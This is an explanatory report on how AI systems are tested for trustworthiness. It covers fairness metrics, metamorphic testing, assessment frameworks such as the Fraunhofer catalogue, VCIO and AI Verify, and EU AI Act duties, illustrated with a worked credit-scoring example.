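# Testing AI systems for trustworthiness, and what to do when the requirements conflict

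## What does it mean to test an AI system for trustworthiness?

An AI system is usually called trustworthy if it performs its task well and also has properties such as treating people fairly, coping with noisy or hostile inputs, protecting personal data and letting outsiders see how it reaches its results. The full list varies by author. Testing a system for trustworthiness means checking how far it has each property in a particular use, and whether that is enough. AI models now help to decide who gets a loan, which job applicants get an interview and what a medical scan shows, and governments, standards bodies and researchers have built frameworks for testing them. These frameworks borrow many of their methods from software testing, but some of the basic assumptions of software testing fail for models that learn their behaviour from data.

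### Where the requirements come from

The word "trustworthy" came to AI from an older field, trustworthy computing. In *Trustworthy AI*, Wing (2020) traces that field to a 1999 report of the US National Academies and a memo that Bill Gates sent to Microsoft's staff in 2002. Over two decades, the word came to mean that a computer system had six properties, including reliability, security and privacy. Wing argues that AI needs a longer list, including fairness, robustness, transparency and accountability, and leaves the last entry open for properties "yet to be identified".

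European work on testing starts from the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel the Commission had set up, wrote the guidelines. It published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. The guidelines are not binding. They name seven requirements, which the group later turned into a checklist for developers, the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020).

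A self-assessment checklist is of limited use to an outside assessor. At Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, adapted the seven requirements into six "dimensions" for a catalogue that assessors as well as developers can work through (the German original dates from 2021). The two lists line up roughly like this:

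| EU expert group's requirement | What it asks for | Closest Fraunhofer dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can make informed decisions and keep proper oversight of the system | Autonomy and control |
| Technical robustness and safety | The system is secure, accurate and reliable, with a fallback plan | Reliability; safety and security |
| Privacy and data governance | Personal data stay protected, and the data are of good quality | Data protection |
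| Transparency | People can trace and understand decisions, and know that they are dealing with an AI | Transparency |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | No unfair bias, and access for everyone | Fairness |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Benefit to all people, including future generations, and care for the environment | None |
| Accountability | Someone answers for the outcomes, and people harmed can seek redress | None (auditability comes under transparency) |

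The missing row for society and the environment is presumably deliberate. The Fraunhofer catalogue deals with one application at a time, and an assessor examining a single product can say little about its effect on democracy, which the EU checklist includes. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) reviews 183 publications and also arrives at six requirements, but they are a different six because it keeps accountability and treats societal well-being as underlying all the others. So the lists differ mainly in where they draw the boundaries between properties. All three include fairness, transparency, robustness, privacy and some form of human control.

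### A credit model and the basic terms

Suppose a bank uses a learned model to decide on loan applications. The bank has 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, A and B. In group A, 800 people would repay a loan. The model approves 720 of them, and 60 of the 200 who would not repay. In group B, 600 people would repay. The model approves 480 of them, and 80 of the 400 who would not repay.

| | Would repay, approved | Would repay, refused | Would not repay, approved | Would not repay, refused |
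|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 720 | 80 | 60 | 140 |
| Group B | 480 | 120 | 80 | 320 |

Whether this model is trustworthy depends on what the bank and its customers expect of it and what the law requires. A *requirement* is a property the system is supposed to have, such as fairness. A *metric* is a quantity a tester measures to judge how far the system meets the requirement, and a *tolerance* is the largest acceptable error or gap on that metric.

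Machine translation shows how a metric and a tolerance fit together. The BLEU score compares a machine's translation with a human one on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is a perfect match. In an example that Poretschkin and colleagues take from Germany's standardisation roadmap for AI, a translation of a social media post should score at least 35 and a translation of a medical letter at least 45. The tolerance is therefore 65 points for the post but only 55 for the letter, where mistakes are more dangerous. Ahuja, Belaid and colleagues point out in *Opening the Software Engineering Toolbox for the Assessment of Trustworthy AI* that no such score exists for trustworthiness as a whole, so an assessment has to combine several techniques.

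Testing techniques include technical tests and process checks. A *technical test* measures something about the data, the model or the running application, such as how many mistakes the credit model makes on 2,000 applications. A *process check* inspects documents and procedures, for example to see whether the bank recorded where its training data came from and whether anyone is responsible for answering complaints. Each can miss problems the other would catch. A bank may keep thorough records of a model that treats one group badly, or have a model that scores well when tested but that nobody monitors afterwards. The mix of tests and checks also depends on the requirement. Kowald and colleagues find established metrics for technical properties such as accuracy, while human-centred properties call for judgments about ethics, law and culture, which a tester cannot measure from a model's output.

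An *audit* is a structured examination of a system against stated criteria, normally by someone who did not build it, and it can draw on both techniques. An auditor may rely on the developer's documented test results or run new tests. The Fraunhofer catalogue allows either, but new tests are stronger evidence because the developer has some say in which results are documented. *Certification* adds an independent body's formal confirmation that the system met the criteria. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act proposed requiring a related procedure, the conformity assessment, for "high-risk" systems, with official bodies carrying it out where necessary.

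### Why a learned model is harder to test than ordinary software

*Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) defines software testing as any activity that aims to find differences between existing and required behaviour. This assumes that somebody can specify the required behaviour. For a program that calculates monthly loan instalments, the specification is a formula, so a tester can calculate the right instalment separately and compare. Nobody has a formula for who will repay, so the bank's developers supplied past loans and their outcomes, and a training algorithm adjusted the model's parameters until its answers fitted them. The developers can specify the goal (approve the people who will repay) but not the correct output for each application. When the model goes wrong, the fault may be in the data, the training program or the software library that program uses.

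Testers call a way of determining whether an output is right or wrong an *oracle*, and the lack of one the *oracle problem*. The problem is inherent in the purpose of machine learning. Zhang and colleagues quote an old remark by the computer scientists Davis and Weyuker that nobody would write such programs if they already knew the answers. The problem is especially awkward in credit, because a bank learns whether people repay only by lending to them. The table above shows the 80 people in group A and the 120 in group B whom the model wrongly refuses only because the example stipulates them; in a real bank's records, they would look just like the 140 and 320 whom it rightly refuses. Systems that produce text are also hard to test because one request can have many acceptable answers. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), correctness is often "distributional rather than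 point-valued" for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with the help of other software.

Even when the tester knows all the right answers, one wrong output proves little, because a learned model will always make some mistakes and there is no faulty line of code to correct. The error rate matters more, and the measured rate depends on which cases the tester picks. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates this with an image classifier that gets 95% of cats and 85% of dogs right, and whose supplier has promised 90% accuracy. One tester tries 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94%. Another tries 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. The system passes the first test and fails the second, although both testers calculated correctly. With the mix of animals found in Germany, about three dogs to every four cats, its accuracy would be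 90.7%. Chance also affects the result. In a random sample of 1,000 images, a system with a true accuracy of 90.7% would score below 90% about one time in five.

Test cases have to represent each condition of use in proportion to how often it occurs, and somebody has to know those proportions. A bank that tests its model on last year's applicants assumes that next year's will resemble them.

Testers have to choose which cases to try because, as Wing notes, checking inputs one by one is impossible for a large system. A loan form with twenty fields and twenty possible answers in each allows about 10²⁶ different applications, and testing them all at a million a second would take more than three trillion years. Ordinary programs also have huge numbers of possible inputs, but a tester can read the code, see where it branches, and try an input or two for each branch. A neural network has no branches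 that a person can read in this way, so researchers have proposed substitutes, such as counting how many of the network's artificial neurons a set of tests activates. Wiesbrock grants that such counts can point to systematic errors but objects that they don't show whether the system is good enough for its use. This objection seems right, because a test set could activate every neuron and still contain no applicant like the ones the bank will meet.

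### Testing without the right answer

*Metamorphic testing* avoids the oracle problem by comparing two outputs instead of judging one. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed it in 1998, and *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) explains the procedure. The tester takes any input (the source input), changes it in a known way to make a second one (the follow-up input), and runs the system on both. The tester only needs to know how the two outputs should relate, not what either should be. For instance, if a program squares numbers, flipping the sign of the input must leave the result unchanged. If the outputs break the relation, at least one is wrong. Once someone has thought of the relation, a computer can generate and check millions of pairs without human labelling.

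Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, describe a model that sorts loan applicants into four classes of loan (no, low, medium, high) by income, number of children and length of current contract. A longer contract, with everything else the same, must not lead to a smaller loan. For an applicant with an income of $30,000, no children and a contract length of 9, the model's answer is "high". When the contract length is changed to 10, the answer drops to "medium". This shows that something is wrong, even to someone who doesn't know which loan the applicant ought to get. The model had classified all five of its training examples correctly, so comparing its answers with those known ones would not have revealed the problem.

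That was a toy model, but the fault is also common in models trained on real data. Sharma and Wehrheim trained 90 models, using nine learning algorithms on ten public datasets, and their search found violations of this kind in 68. Two of the 68 came from an algorithm with a setting that is supposed to prevent such violations. The total needs some caution, because the researchers relied partly on their own assumptions about which attributes should only ever push a prediction upwards. In one dataset, for example, they assumed that greater age should never make a model less likely to predict that a person earns at least $50,000, but a model that predicts a lower income at 75 than at 55 may well be right.

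A metamorphic test is only as good as its relation, and good relations are harder to find for language. In *LLMORPH* (2026), a paper on its testing tool, Terragni's group reports running about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three language models since superseded, including OpenAI's GPT-4. A typical relation was that rewording the input should not change the answer. On average, 18% of the tests failed, but when the researchers checked 937 of the failures by hand, only about 62% were real faults. In the others, for example, the rewording had changed the meaning, or the two answers differed but were both acceptable. The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

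Metamorphic tests can also miss errors that a model makes consistently. For example, a credit model that refused every applicant would satisfy the contract relation. These tests are best used alongside tests with known answers. The *LLMORPH* experiments support this, since metamorphic tests exposed faults that the labelled tests had missed.

### Why requirements can pull against each other

A system that could pass each test separately may be unable to pass them all together, because every metric depends on the same model, and a change that improves one number usually changes others. If the bank makes it easier for group B to get a loan, it will refuse fewer people who would have repaid but lend to more people who will not. More generally, Wing writes that people might give up some accuracy for a fairer model. Other conflicts come from how developers meet a requirement. Deep neural networks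 may recognise images better than simpler models, but their results are harder to trace, and Poretschkin and colleagues warn that a developer who reveals a model's settings for transparency can open new lines of attack. Conflict can also arise within a single requirement, because some reasonable definitions of fairness are incompatible with each other.

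## How does a framework turn a broad requirement into something that can be checked?

An assessor cannot check whether the bank's credit model is fair until someone has decided which groups it might disadvantage, which differences in treatment count as unfair, and how large a difference is acceptable. Frameworks differ mainly in who makes these decisions. The Fraunhofer catalogue leaves them to the developer and the assessor but requires a written justification for each, so that an outsider can trace how a broad requirement became a number. The procedure starts with possible harms, derives measurable criteria from them, and then uses the evidence to reach a judgment.

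### Describing the application and the harm it could do

The assessment starts with an *AI profile*, a short description of what the application does, its inputs and outputs, and how its parts fit together. The profile must also list settings where the application should not be used. The bank's profile might state that the model handles consumer loans but not mortgages.

The profile defines what is being assessed. Poretschkin and colleagues distinguish the trained model from the *AI component*, which is the model plus the steps that prepare its inputs and process its outputs, and from the *embedding*, which is the ordinary software around that component. In the bank, the model might produce a probability of repayment, and the component might compare it with a cut-off to give a yes or no. The embedding might then apply an old rule that refuses anyone who has lived at their address for less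 than a year. The catalogue covers the whole chain because the final decision affects applicants, whichever part produced it. If people in group B move house more often, the address rule could make the application unfair even when the model is fair.

Next, the assessor rates the *protection requirement* of each of the six dimensions as low, medium or high, according to how much harm a failure could do. The idea comes from IT-Grundschutz, the German government's method for securing computer systems. For fairness, the catalogue's examples of a high rating include automated credit lending, visa decisions and university admissions. It rates suggesting whom to tag in a photo as medium and predicting machine failures as low.

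Once a low rating for a dimension has been justified in writing, that dimension needs no further examination, which saves work in a catalogue of more than 160 pages. Reliability is the only dimension that can never be rated low. Poretschkin and colleagues argue that if nobody minded when an application was wrong, a program that gave random answers could replace it.

Developers have a motive to argue for a low rating because it saves them so much work. The catalogue's own rating of personalised advertising as low for fairness looks too lenient, because the low category excludes applications that process data revealing age, gender or ethnic origin, and much personalised advertising relies on such data. Advertisements for jobs or flats can also affect people's lives considerably.

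### From risks to criteria

A high rating means the bank has to work through both *risk areas* in the fairness dimension. One covers unfair behaviour that the model learns during development. The other, "control of dynamics", covers deterioration in fairness once the application is running.

For the development risks, the bank first lists the groups that the model might disadvantage. The catalogue starts from the German General Equal Treatment Act, which covers ethnic origin, gender, religion, disability, age and sexual identity, and the bank has to add any other group at risk in its business. It then has to state which unequal treatment is acceptable. Poretschkin and colleagues give the example of insurance, where a premium that rises with age may be appropriate because age can be related to cost, while a car insurance premium that depends on gender is undesirable. The bank might decide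 that it may refuse people whose income is too low for the loan, but may not use membership of group B as a reason to refuse people who would repay. Its *objective* is then that, among people who would repay, membership of group B should make no material difference to the chance of a loan.

An objective is checked against *criteria*. Each criterion is normally a metric with a tolerance, which the catalogue calls a "target interval". The catalogue lists 19 definitions of fairness from which the bank can derive a metric. Equal opportunity fits the objective best. It requires that the same share of qualified people in each group receive the favourable decision. The model approves 720 of the 800 people in group A who would repay, or 90%, and 480 of the 600 in group B, or 80%. If the bank has set its tolerance at 5 percentage points, the model fails the criterion, because the gap is 10 points.

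The 5-point figure is made up for this example. Poretschkin and colleagues deliberately left thresholds out of the catalogue because a figure that suits one application would be too strict or too lax for another. Instead, the bank has to explain why its metric and tolerance fit the objective, how it deals with conflicting definitions of fairness, and how it will measure bias in both the training data and the decisions. Where no number captures an objective, a qualitative criterion is enough.

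### Measures and the judgment on them

The bank now has to reduce the gap and prove that it has done so. The catalogue sorts *measures* by where they take effect. For each measure, it specifies whether the bank must provide a document, a test report, a description of a process or some combination. It therefore mixes what this report calls technical tests and process checks.

| Where the measure applies | What the catalogue requires for fairness | What the bank might supply |
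|---|---|---|
| Data | A check for bias, and either a correction or a reason for making none | Repayment rates by group, and new weights for the training records |
| AI component | An account of how the model's design supports fairness, and tests on unseen data | The equal-opportunity gap on 2,000 new applications |
| Embedding | Tests of the whole application, including the surrounding software | The same gap after the address rule has run |
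| Operation | Monitoring of the application's decisions | A regular report on the gap, and a named person who acts on it |

The bank also has to explain why each correction to the data should improve the metric it chose. One correction in the catalogue is reweighing, which gives each training record a weight. The weight is the share of records that would have that group and outcome if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual share. Suppose the training data have the same mix as the 2,000 applicants, so that half the records come from group B and 70% of all records are repaid loans. If group and outcome were unrelated, 35% of all records would be repaid loans in group B. The actual share is 30%, so each of these records gets a weight of 35/30, or about 1.17, while each repaid loan in group A gets 35/40, or about 0.88. After weighting, both groups appear to repay at the same rate of 70%.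 This pushes the model towards approving equal shares of all applicants in each group, but the bank's metric covers only applicants who would repay. The bank would therefore need a test to show that reweighing also narrows the gap between the groups on that metric.

Suppose that, on new loan applications, the retrained component approves 90% of the people in group A who would repay and 86% of those in group B. The 4-point gap is within the bank's tolerance of 5 points. But when the bank tests the whole system, the address rule lowers the shares to 89% and 83%, and the gap grows to 6 points, which exceeds the tolerance.

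In the *overall assessment* of the risk area, the assessor records this as a discrepancy, which doesn't automatically mean failure. In the *summary* of the dimension, the assessor then brings together the discrepancies from both risk areas and rates the residual risk as negligible, non-negligible but acceptable, or unacceptable, in view of the protection requirement. The catalogue doesn't specify whether a gap one point too large is acceptable when that requirement is high. One assessor might insist that the bank drop the address rule, while another might accept the result because, with samples of this size, chance alone can move the measured gap by almost 4 points either way. The summary must also include side effects on other dimensions, which the assessor weighs at the end of the whole procedure.

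The same steps apply to control of dynamics. Poretschkin and colleagues distinguish *model drift*, where an application that keeps learning picks up unfair behaviour from new data, from *concept drift*, where conditions outside the application change, for instance because a new law forbids a distinction that used to be legal. The bank has to decide how often to measure the gap again and assign someone to watch for legal changes. An application can pass before it goes into operation, when the assessor has seen only a plan for monitoring, so a later assessment should check that the bank carries out the plan.

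The main weakness of this procedure is that its results are hard to compare. A second bank with an identical model could set its tolerance at 12 points and meet its criterion without changing anything. The only safeguard is a written justification for the tolerance, reviewed by an assessor who is willing to reject a poor one.

### Fixed scores and open reports

The VCIO model removes much of this discretion. The AI Ethics Impact Group, led by the German engineering association VDE and the Bertelsmann foundation, presented it in *From Principles to Practice* (2020). The letters stand for values, criteria, indicators and observables. Criteria spell out what a value such as transparency involves. Each criterion has indicators, which are questions an assessor can answer, and each indicator has a fixed set of possible answers, called observables, each with a fixed score. For example, one criterion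 for transparency is disclosure of where data came from, and one of its indicators is whether the developer documented that origin. The answers range from comprehensive logging of the data (best) to no documentation (worst).

Two assessors who find the same facts should therefore arrive at the same score, and a buyer can compare two products. But the designers have to foresee the useful questions for every kind of system, and these tend to be about what the developer did. For the credit model, an indicator might cover whether the bank tests for differences between groups, with "regularly, by an outside body" as the top answer. The bank could earn the top score even with a gap of 10 points, unless another indicator measured the size of the gap. To score the gap, the designers would need a tolerance that suited every lender, which the Fraunhofer researchers thought impossible.

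Singapore's AI Verify combines checks of a company's procedures with technical tests of its model. The country's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched it as a pilot in 2022 and released the software as open source in 2023. It covers eleven principles, among them fairness, robustness, data governance and human oversight. For all eleven, the company answers questions about its procedures and points to documents as evidence. The technical tests cover only fairness, explainability and robustness. The company runs them on its own computers, so it doesn't have to send its model or its customers' data elsewhere. The original toolkit was for models that classify cases or predict numbers, such as the credit model, and not for systems that generate text.

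For the bank, the toolkit would calculate error rates for groups A and B and report them alongside the answers from the process checks. The report would not include a verdict on whether the model is fair, because AI Verify sets no ethical standard or pass mark. The authority also warns that a tested system may still have risks or biases. The report is useful to a reader who knows how large a gap in error rates to accept, such as a regulator or a large customer, but a loan applicant would learn little from it.

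| Framework | Who chooses the metric | Who sets the acceptable level | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraunhofer catalogue | Developer or assessor, with reasons | Developer or assessor, with reasons | A judgment on the residual risk |
| VCIO | The model's designers, through the indicators | The designers fix the scores; the use determines which score is enough | A rating for each value |
| AI Verify | The company, from the toolkit's list | Whoever reads the report | Measurements and documented answers |

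Research offers little help in choosing between these designs, because it has not produced agreed criteria either. In *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024), McCormack and Bendechache reviewed 63 publications against the EU expert group's seven requirements. They found no consistent approach to evaluation and little standardisation of criteria, metrics or benchmarks. There were many metrics for fairness, several for technical robustness and a handful for privacy and transparency, but none for human oversight, accountability or societal well-being. This partly explains why frameworks use process checks for those last three instead.

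The survey attributes part of the problem to the need to tailor an evaluation to each use, and lending is a good example. Fairness in lending is among the best-researched cases, but McCormack and Bendechache report that Lee and Floridi found no existing fairness metric suitable for mortgages and had to combine existing ones into a new one. So more research may not produce a single agreed metric, but a standard could still specify how developers must choose a metric and what they must disclose.

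### Language models

Tailoring is harder when a model has no particular use. A *foundation model*, such as the language model behind a chatbot, learns from very large and varied data, and developers then adapt it to many tasks. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (Mock, Schmidt and colleagues at Fraunhofer IAIS, 2024) argues that trustworthiness can be established only for a specific application of such a model, not for the model in general. One reason is that evidence for an open-ended set of tasks can never be complete. Another is that requirements conflict, and their relative weight depends on the use. The possible harm also depends on the use. Software that recognises people in camera images could switch on a porch light or help drive a driverless train, and failing to detect a person could do far more harm in the train's case.

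Mock and colleagues therefore keep the catalogue's procedure and fit the choice of a foundation model into it. They describe six steps:

1. Define what the application should do and which inputs it must handle.
2. Analyse the risks and set metrics with target values.
3. Choose a foundation model, with the help of public benchmarks.
4. Select data for adapting and testing it.
5. Develop and test the application.
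6. Monitor it in operation.

Suppose the bank uses a language model to read applicants' letters and payslips and pass their income to the credit model. The first step would specify the languages and types of document. The second might set a tolerance for invented figures, since an income that appears in no document could change whether someone gets a loan. In the third step, a public benchmark (a standard set of test questions with a scoring method) can narrow down the candidates, but good results on general texts don't show that a model can read payslips, so the bank also needs its own test documents. It also has to check the data it uses to adapt the model, because biased examples can make the resulting system discriminate even if the original model did not.

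In *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues translated the EU AI Act into technical requirements for language models. They started from six ethical principles behind the Act, which largely match the expert group's requirements. They derived 18 technical requirements from these principles and assigned benchmarks to the ones they could measure. When they tested twelve models, all since superseded, they found weaknesses particularly in robustness, safety, diversity and fairness. They also found gaps in the benchmarks.

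If Mock and colleagues are right, a COMPL-AI score cannot establish that an application complies with the law. That seems correct for the duties on high-risk systems, which apply to a particular use, such as credit scoring. But a bank that cannot inspect a supplier's training data can still use the scores to compare candidate models by legal principle instead of by academic task.

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) covers language models, agents, and systems that combine text with images or sound. It evaluates them on eight dimensions: capability, robustness, safety, fairness, transparency, governance, oversight and efficiency. The tester scores a language model on its outputs and an agent on its whole sequence of actions, including whether it recovers from errors and stops when a person tells it to. A fixed rule then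 converts each score into a band from 0 ("unacceptable") to 4 ("excellent"), and the tester reports a profile of all eight dimensions, with a margin of uncertainty for every score.

Some results override the normal bands. If at least 20% of an agent's actions are unsafe, its safety band drops to 0. If it asks for confirmation in fewer than 80% of the cases where it should, its oversight band cannot exceed 1. The tester also discards any benchmark with a contamination score of 0.40 or higher, because a benchmark is no longer useful when the model has seen its questions in training.

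The common bands make different systems easier to compare, but they have the same problem as fixed scores. By default, an accuracy of 60% to 80% counts as "good" and anything higher as "excellent". A language model that made the bank's decisions with the same results as the credit model would be right in 1,660 of 2,000 cases, or 83%, which is "excellent". A system that approved every applicant would be right in 1,400 cases, or 70%, and would still rate as "good" for accuracy. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds need to be calibrated for particular uses and that nobody has yet validated the framework across real deployments. They do not intend it to replace a legal conformity assessment. The framework's first version defines several tests for groups of agents that act together, but none of these tests work yet.

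### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, turns several of these requirements into legal duties. It applies the strictest rules to "high-risk" uses, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page names credit scoring as one of them. Articles 9 to 15 set out what such a system must satisfy:

| Article | Subject | What it requires, in short |
|---|---|---|
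| 9 | Risk management | Identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and test against metrics and thresholds defined in advance |
| 10 | Data governance | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and examine them for bias |
| 11 | Technical documentation | Prepare documents that show compliance before the system goes on the market |
| 12 | Record-keeping | Build the system so that it logs events automatically |
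| 13 | Transparency | Give the organisations that use the system enough information to interpret its output |
| 14 | Human oversight | Enable people to understand, override and stop the system |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each, and state the accuracy metrics in the instructions |

The Act sets no numerical tolerance in any of these articles. It also has no separate article on fairness, which it covers mainly through the duty to look for bias in the data. As in the Fraunhofer procedure, the provider has to choose metrics and thresholds that suit the purpose. For credit scoring, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body, so a bank that builds its own model would set the tolerance, run the test and declare the result.

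These duties do not apply yet. They were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, changed the timetable. Its preamble lists the late preparation of standards as one cause of unexpectedly heavy burdens on companies. According to the European Commission, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products such as toys, by which time the whole Act will apply. Separate duties for general-purpose models, which include large language models, have applied since August 2025.

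A bank cannot calculate a gap between ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to which group, and European data protection law restricts the use of that information. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process it under strict safeguards to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary.

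*Harmonised standards* fill in details that the Act leaves open. European standards bodies write these technical documents at the Commission's request. The first for the AI Act is EN 18286, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. It covers quality management, meaning how a company that provides AI systems organises its work, and applies to all sectors. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, the Commission then cited the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, with effect from 14 October 2026. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry for the standard, explains that citation brings a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities presume that whoever follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

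EN 18286 covers the duty in Article 17 to have a quality management system, which is separate from the articles on the AI system itself. As of December 2026, the standards on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and bias are still drafts or new projects. A bank can therefore follow a cited standard when it organises its testing, but it has no cited standard for deciding how accurate its credit model should be or whether a 6-point gap between groups is too large.

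## How is fairness tested?

The bank in the running example measured fairness by a single gap, the difference in approval rates between people in groups A and B who would repay. The bank could calculate several other gaps from the same decisions, and whether the model is judged fair can depend on which one the bank reports. Testers can also look for unfairness without starting from group averages, by changing one trait of an applicant to see whether the decision changes, or by examining the data before anyone trains a model.

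### Four ways to compare groups

The credit example has four counts for each group. Let TP be the number of people who would repay and get a loan, and FN the number who would repay but get a refusal. FP is the number who would not repay but get a loan, and TN the number who would not repay and get a refusal. Four common definitions of fairness each require one rate to be equal across the groups:

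| Definition | Rate that must be equal | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Approval rate | (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | 780/1,000 = 78% | 560/1,000 = 56% |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate: approvals among people who would repay | TP / (TP + FN) | 720/800 = 90% | 480/600 = 80% |
| Equal false positive rates | Approvals among people who would not repay | FP / (FP + TN) | 60/200 = 30% | 80/400 = 20% |
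| Predictive parity | Precision: people who would repay, among those approved | TP / (TP + FP) | 720/780 = 92.3% | 480/560 = 85.7% |

The model violates all four, but the gaps don't all suggest bias against the same group. People in group B get fewer loans overall, and those who would repay are wrongly refused twice as often (20% against 10%). But approved applicants from group B are also more likely to default (lower precision), which a lender could read as a sign that the model is too lenient with them. It is also unclear whether a high false positive rate favours a group, because people who cannot repay get the money but also a debt.

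Testers often express demographic parity as a ratio, which for the credit model is 56/78, or 0.72. New York City's bias audit law requires employers to publish similar ratios for automated hiring tools, and US hiring guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. The credit model falls below that threshold, but so would a model that made no mistakes. The *base rate*, meaning the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome is true, is 80% in group A and 60% in group B. A model that made no mistakes would approve exactly those shares, for a ratio of 0.75.

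Demographic parity can still be a useful metric. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (Napolitano, 2026) points out that base rates may differ because of past discrimination, and a bank that takes them as given would perpetuate the effects of that discrimination. The choice of definition matters because no model that approves anyone can satisfy all four when base rates differ.

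The definitions also differ in what a bank has to know. It can calculate approval rates from its decisions alone. To calculate precision, it has to wait to see which borrowers repay. The true and false positive rates also depend on what the refused applicants would have done, which the bank never observes. It could lend to a random sample of the people its model would refuse, which costs money, or estimate their behaviour from similar borrowers. If it estimates, the accuracy of the fairness result depends on the accuracy of the estimate. That the approval ratio needs so little data may be one reason why it remains popular despite its obvious flaw.

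### How many applicants a test needs

A measured gap comes from a sample of applicants, and another sample would give a somewhat different one. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty: if testers drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap. For a gap between two rates p, measured on n people in each group, the usual approximation is

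gap ± 1.96 × √[ p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B ]

For equal opportunity, the rates are 0.9 among the 800 people in one group who would repay and 0.8 among the 600 in the other. The margin of error is 3.8 points, so the interval for the 10-point gap runs from about 6 to 14 points. With a tenth as many applicants (80 and 60 who would repay) and the same rates, the interval runs from about −2 to 22 points.

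The conclusion depends on how the interval compares with the tolerance:

| Tolerance | 2,000 applicants: 6 to 14 points | 200 applicants: −2 to 22 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | The gap is too large | Undecided |
| 12 points | Undecided | Undecided |
| 15 points | The gap is acceptable | Undecided |

With 200 applicants, the bank could truthfully report no statistically significant difference between the groups, because the interval includes zero. But the data are also compatible with a gap of 22 points, so this result should not be taken as evidence of fairness. If "not significant" counts as a pass, a bank improves its chances of passing by testing fewer people. An *equivalence test* removes this incentive by requiring the bank to show that the whole interval lies within the tolerance. The bank would need about 7,300 applicants to show that a measured gap of 10 points is within a tolerance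 of 12.

Even the retrained model's 4-point gap, which looked acceptable against the tolerance of 5, would not meet this demanding rule. With another 2,000 applicants of the same mix, the interval runs from 0.5 to 7.5 points, so the test doesn't establish that the true gap is within the tolerance.

The total number of applicants can also be misleading, because each metric uses only some of them. The false positive rates differ by 10 points too, but they are calculated from only 200 and 400 people, and the interval for the difference is 3 to 17 points. The uncertainty is greater for small minorities. If a third group made up 2% of 2,000 applicants and had the same rates as group B, only about 24 of its members would repay, and the margin of error on their approval rate alone would be about 16 points either way. A bank can get a larger sample by pooling several years of applications, as long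 as neither the model nor the applicants changed much over that period.

### Changing one trait at a time

A gap between groups doesn't show what caused it. A tester can check whether group membership changes the decision by submitting the same application twice with only the group changed. This is a metamorphic test whose relation is that the output must stay the same. If the model refuses a loan to an applicant from group B with an income of €30,000 but approves the otherwise identical application from group A, it has treated the two differently because of their group.

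*Fairness Testing* (2017) introduced Themis, an early tool that tests software for discrimination automatically. Themis generates random applications, varies the protected trait in each, and estimates the share for which the decision changes. The paper found that discrimination was common in the software it examined, even in programs designed to be fair.

Random generation wastes effort when violations are rare. The survey *Fairness Testing* (2022) describes how later tools search in two phases instead. Aequitas first samples inputs at random until it finds some violations. It then makes small changes to the unprotected attributes of those inputs, such as income or account age, and checks for more violations. This works because models tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so violations cluster. According to *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*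 (2021), Aequitas also keeps a running estimate of which attributes are most likely to lead to another violation when changed. That paper's own tool, ADF, uses the network's gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to each input, to choose a separate search direction for every application. ADF finds violations more often but needs access to the model's internals, which an outside auditor may not have.

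A developer can use the violations to retrain the model, but their number is a poor measure of how often they affect real applicants. Aequitas concentrates its tests near violations it has already found, so the share of violations among its tests is bound to be high. Themis avoids this distortion by generating applicants at random, but that can produce impossible ones, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job.

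A more basic problem arises when the model never receives the protected trait, because changing group B to group A then has no effect on any decision. The model passes even if it uses postcodes to much the same effect. If a model receives both race and postcode, the tester could change only race and see whether the decision changes, but *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) objects that where neighbourhoods are segregated, this may produce a person who is hardly ever found in reality. It recommends comparing applicants from different groups whose finances are alike. This avoids unrealistic applicants, but somebody must decide which financial features may legitimately affect a loan. If group B has lower incomes because employers discriminate, matching applicants on income removes that disadvantage from the test.

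### Paired tests of language models

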